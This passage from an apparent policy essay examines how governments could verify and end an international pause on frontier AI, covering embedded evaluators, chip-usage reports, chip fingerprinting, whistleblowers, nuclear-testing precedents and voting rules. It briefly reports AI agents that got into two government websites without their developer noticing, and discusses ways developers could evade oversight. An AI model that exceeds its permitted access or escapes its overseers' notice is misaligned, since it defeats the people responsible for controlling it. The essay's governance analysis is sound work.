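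Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Whether this holds for a pause depends on which activities must stop, because each verification method detects some activities well and others hardly at all.

Evaluators inside a company would see the most. Anthropic promised in September to give an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, and had begun to do so by November. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. In the power-grid case, the evaluators could check which jobs were running on the company's computers, confirm that the model's copies had stopped, and ask an engineer why the successor's data centre was still busy.

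They would miss work at a company that had not let them in, and might miss a secret project at one that had. They may also miss things the company itself doesn't know about. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had got into the websites of two US government bodies, and that the company had failed to notice the intrusion. A developer could sincerely report that it had switched off every copy of a model and be wrong.

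Evaluators' reports are also the hardest to share abroad, because they contain so many secrets. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. During a pause, the evaluators could instead publish a signed weekly statement that the named work had stopped. Other governments would then have to trust the evaluators, so a team from several countries would be better than a purely American one.

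Cold War rivals accepted something similar under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspectors stayed off the factory floor, which protected both sides' designs. This method would not work at an AI company, because the dangerous activity happens inside and produces nothing that an inspector at the gate could count.

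Reports on computing use are less intrusive. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that national regulators could require data centres to report how their chips are used, and that an international agency could harmonise and monitor the national systems. The institutes could share these reports fairly easily, because a table of chips, hours and customers reveals little about how a model works.

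These reports suit a ban on large training runs. 1,000 hidden H100s would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. Newer chips are several times faster, but a developer would still need a very large cluster to finish such a run within months, and a cluster of that size draws enough electricity for outsiders to notice. The reports would be less useful against internal use, since a data centre where copies of a model write code looks much like one where they answer customers. They would also not reveal false entries or unregistered chips. Smuggling makes this a practical worry, and Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, mentions a weeks-old smuggling scandal with a suspected Chinese connection.

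Chip-based methods would check whether the reports are true. In a scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer later hands over a record of its training runs, and inspectors repeat small parts of them to see whether the fingerprints match. They need to examine only a sample. If a share f of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors check s chips at random, they find at least one guilty chip with probability

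1 − (1 − f)^s.

If 1% of a developer's chips took part, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Governments could exchange the result as "match" or "no match" without revealing the model. But the method covers only chips that inspectors know about, and it needs hardware and software that a determined state cannot tamper with.

It would also miss progress from better algorithms, which needs few chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that people can also copy such technical knowledge. During a halt to training, researchers could keep inventing training methods that need less computing power, test them on small machines, and use them the day the halt ended.

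Experts disagree about how much this could achieve. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. The same year, Mauricio Baker and others were cautiously positive about combining six largely independent kinds of check, some on chips and some through people. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, however, argues that the problems may have no technical solution. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

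Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), identified a related difficulty in earlier work. When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both are widespread, as is true of AI to an unusual degree, an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also exposes many unrelated secrets.

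*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends developing privacy-preserving ways to inspect chips and building an incomplete verification system early, so that governments can close its gaps quickly once they want to. The network could apply this advice by running a trial in which two institutes check that a willing developer has stopped a harmless training run for a week. If the institutes could not confirm even that, there would be little point in asking China to rely on them.

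Whistleblowers can reveal things that inspectors never thought to look for. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Western governments suspected this but learned the programme's scale only after it had run for well over a decade, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

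A secret training run at an American company would probably leak sooner. If 50 people know about it and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will. But as AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may know about a run, and with only ten the chance falls to 40%. An employee in China would also take a far greater personal risk by reporting than one in California, so relying on employees to report violations would work much better in some countries than in others.

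The institutes could pass tips to each other, and the EU's AI Office already has a channel for whistleblowers. But an American who sent a company's secrets to a foreign government might face a lawsuit or criminal charges. It would be safer for employees to report to their home institute, which would have to tell the others that it had received a serious warning. However, a home government that wanted the work to continue could easily neglect that duty.

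### How a pause would end

The nearest precedent for a pause between rivals ended suddenly. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban, with no treaty or inspections in place. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb the next day. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. The United States responded with a small underground test within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a major series of atmospheric tests.

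The moratorium on nuclear tests lasted almost three years, so rivals can stop without much trust, at least for a while. But the Soviet Union could prepare its tests in secret, and the Americans were worse off for having believed in the pause more than their rival did. France's tests also gave Moscow an excuse to resume testing, and a developer outside an AI pause could give one inside it a similar excuse.

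An expiry date is the simplest way to end a pause. In the clause sketched earlier, a halt lasts 90 days unless the network renews it, so whoever wants the pause to continue has to show that the danger remains. Developers then have a reason to wait and give the testers as little help as possible. In the power-grid case, if the institutes spent the 90 days arguing over access, the copies could start working again with nothing repaired.

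A pause can also outlast its expiry date. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop experiments that made bird flu more transmissible for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, until several governments had issued new safety rules. The delay was probably sensible, but it would give a developer's lawyers a reason to doubt that an AI pause would end on time.

Making the end of a pause depend on a safety test puts the burden on developers to show that they can safely resume. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and other developers pause related work, analyse the capability and take precautions. They resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The Superintelligence Statement applies the same principle much more strictly because it requires broad scientific agreement, which could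 take decades or never come.

The test for ending a pause has to match the danger. The power-grid model will probably still know how to attack a grid after 90 days, so the developer might never be able to resume if the model must first lose this ability. The institutes could instead let grid operators use the model, under supervision, to find and repair weaknesses in their systems, and then repeat the attack on an updated replica. If the attack failed, the institutes could allow the release even though the model was as skilled as before. They would need a separate test for the half-trained successor, which might find weaknesses that the older model had missed.

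In a renewed vote, the institutes could decide either whether to extend the pause or whether to lift it, and the side proposing the decision would have to win enough votes. The choice of question matters most when some institutes cannot take part. In the earlier example, each of the five institutes recognises a dangerous model 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 5% of the time. If one loses access, four remain, and any decision needs three votes.

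| Vote | Pause ends although the model is still dangerous | Pause continues although the model is now harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes needed to extend | 34.8% | 0.05% |
| Three votes needed to lift | 8.4% | 1.4% |

A vote to lift looks much better on these numbers, because it avoids most of the wrong endings and rarely keeps a harmless model paused. Its disadvantage is that two governments could keep a foreign competitor's model off the market indefinitely by telling their institutes to withhold their votes. A compromise would be to require a vote to lift the pause for the first six months and a vote to extend it after that, which would give the testers time to work and the developer a date to plan for.

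Repeated votes also create more chances for error. Even if all five institutes took part and ran new tests every 90 days, a pause on a model that stayed dangerous would last through four extension votes only about half the time. The institutes could reduce this problem by continuing to count strong evidence, such as a recorded break-in, until someone shows that it no longer applies.

Ending a halt to training would be harder if research on methods had continued. At the rate of progress that Epoch AI estimated, the same computation would achieve nearly three times as much after a year's pause, and developers might have bought more chips in the meantime. In a single training run, they could then jump past the model that caused the alarm. Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress would help, because the institutes could let training resume in smaller steps and test the model after each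 one. All the developers would have to accept the same steps, or the first to finish its tests would have the incentive to run ahead that the pause was supposed to remove.
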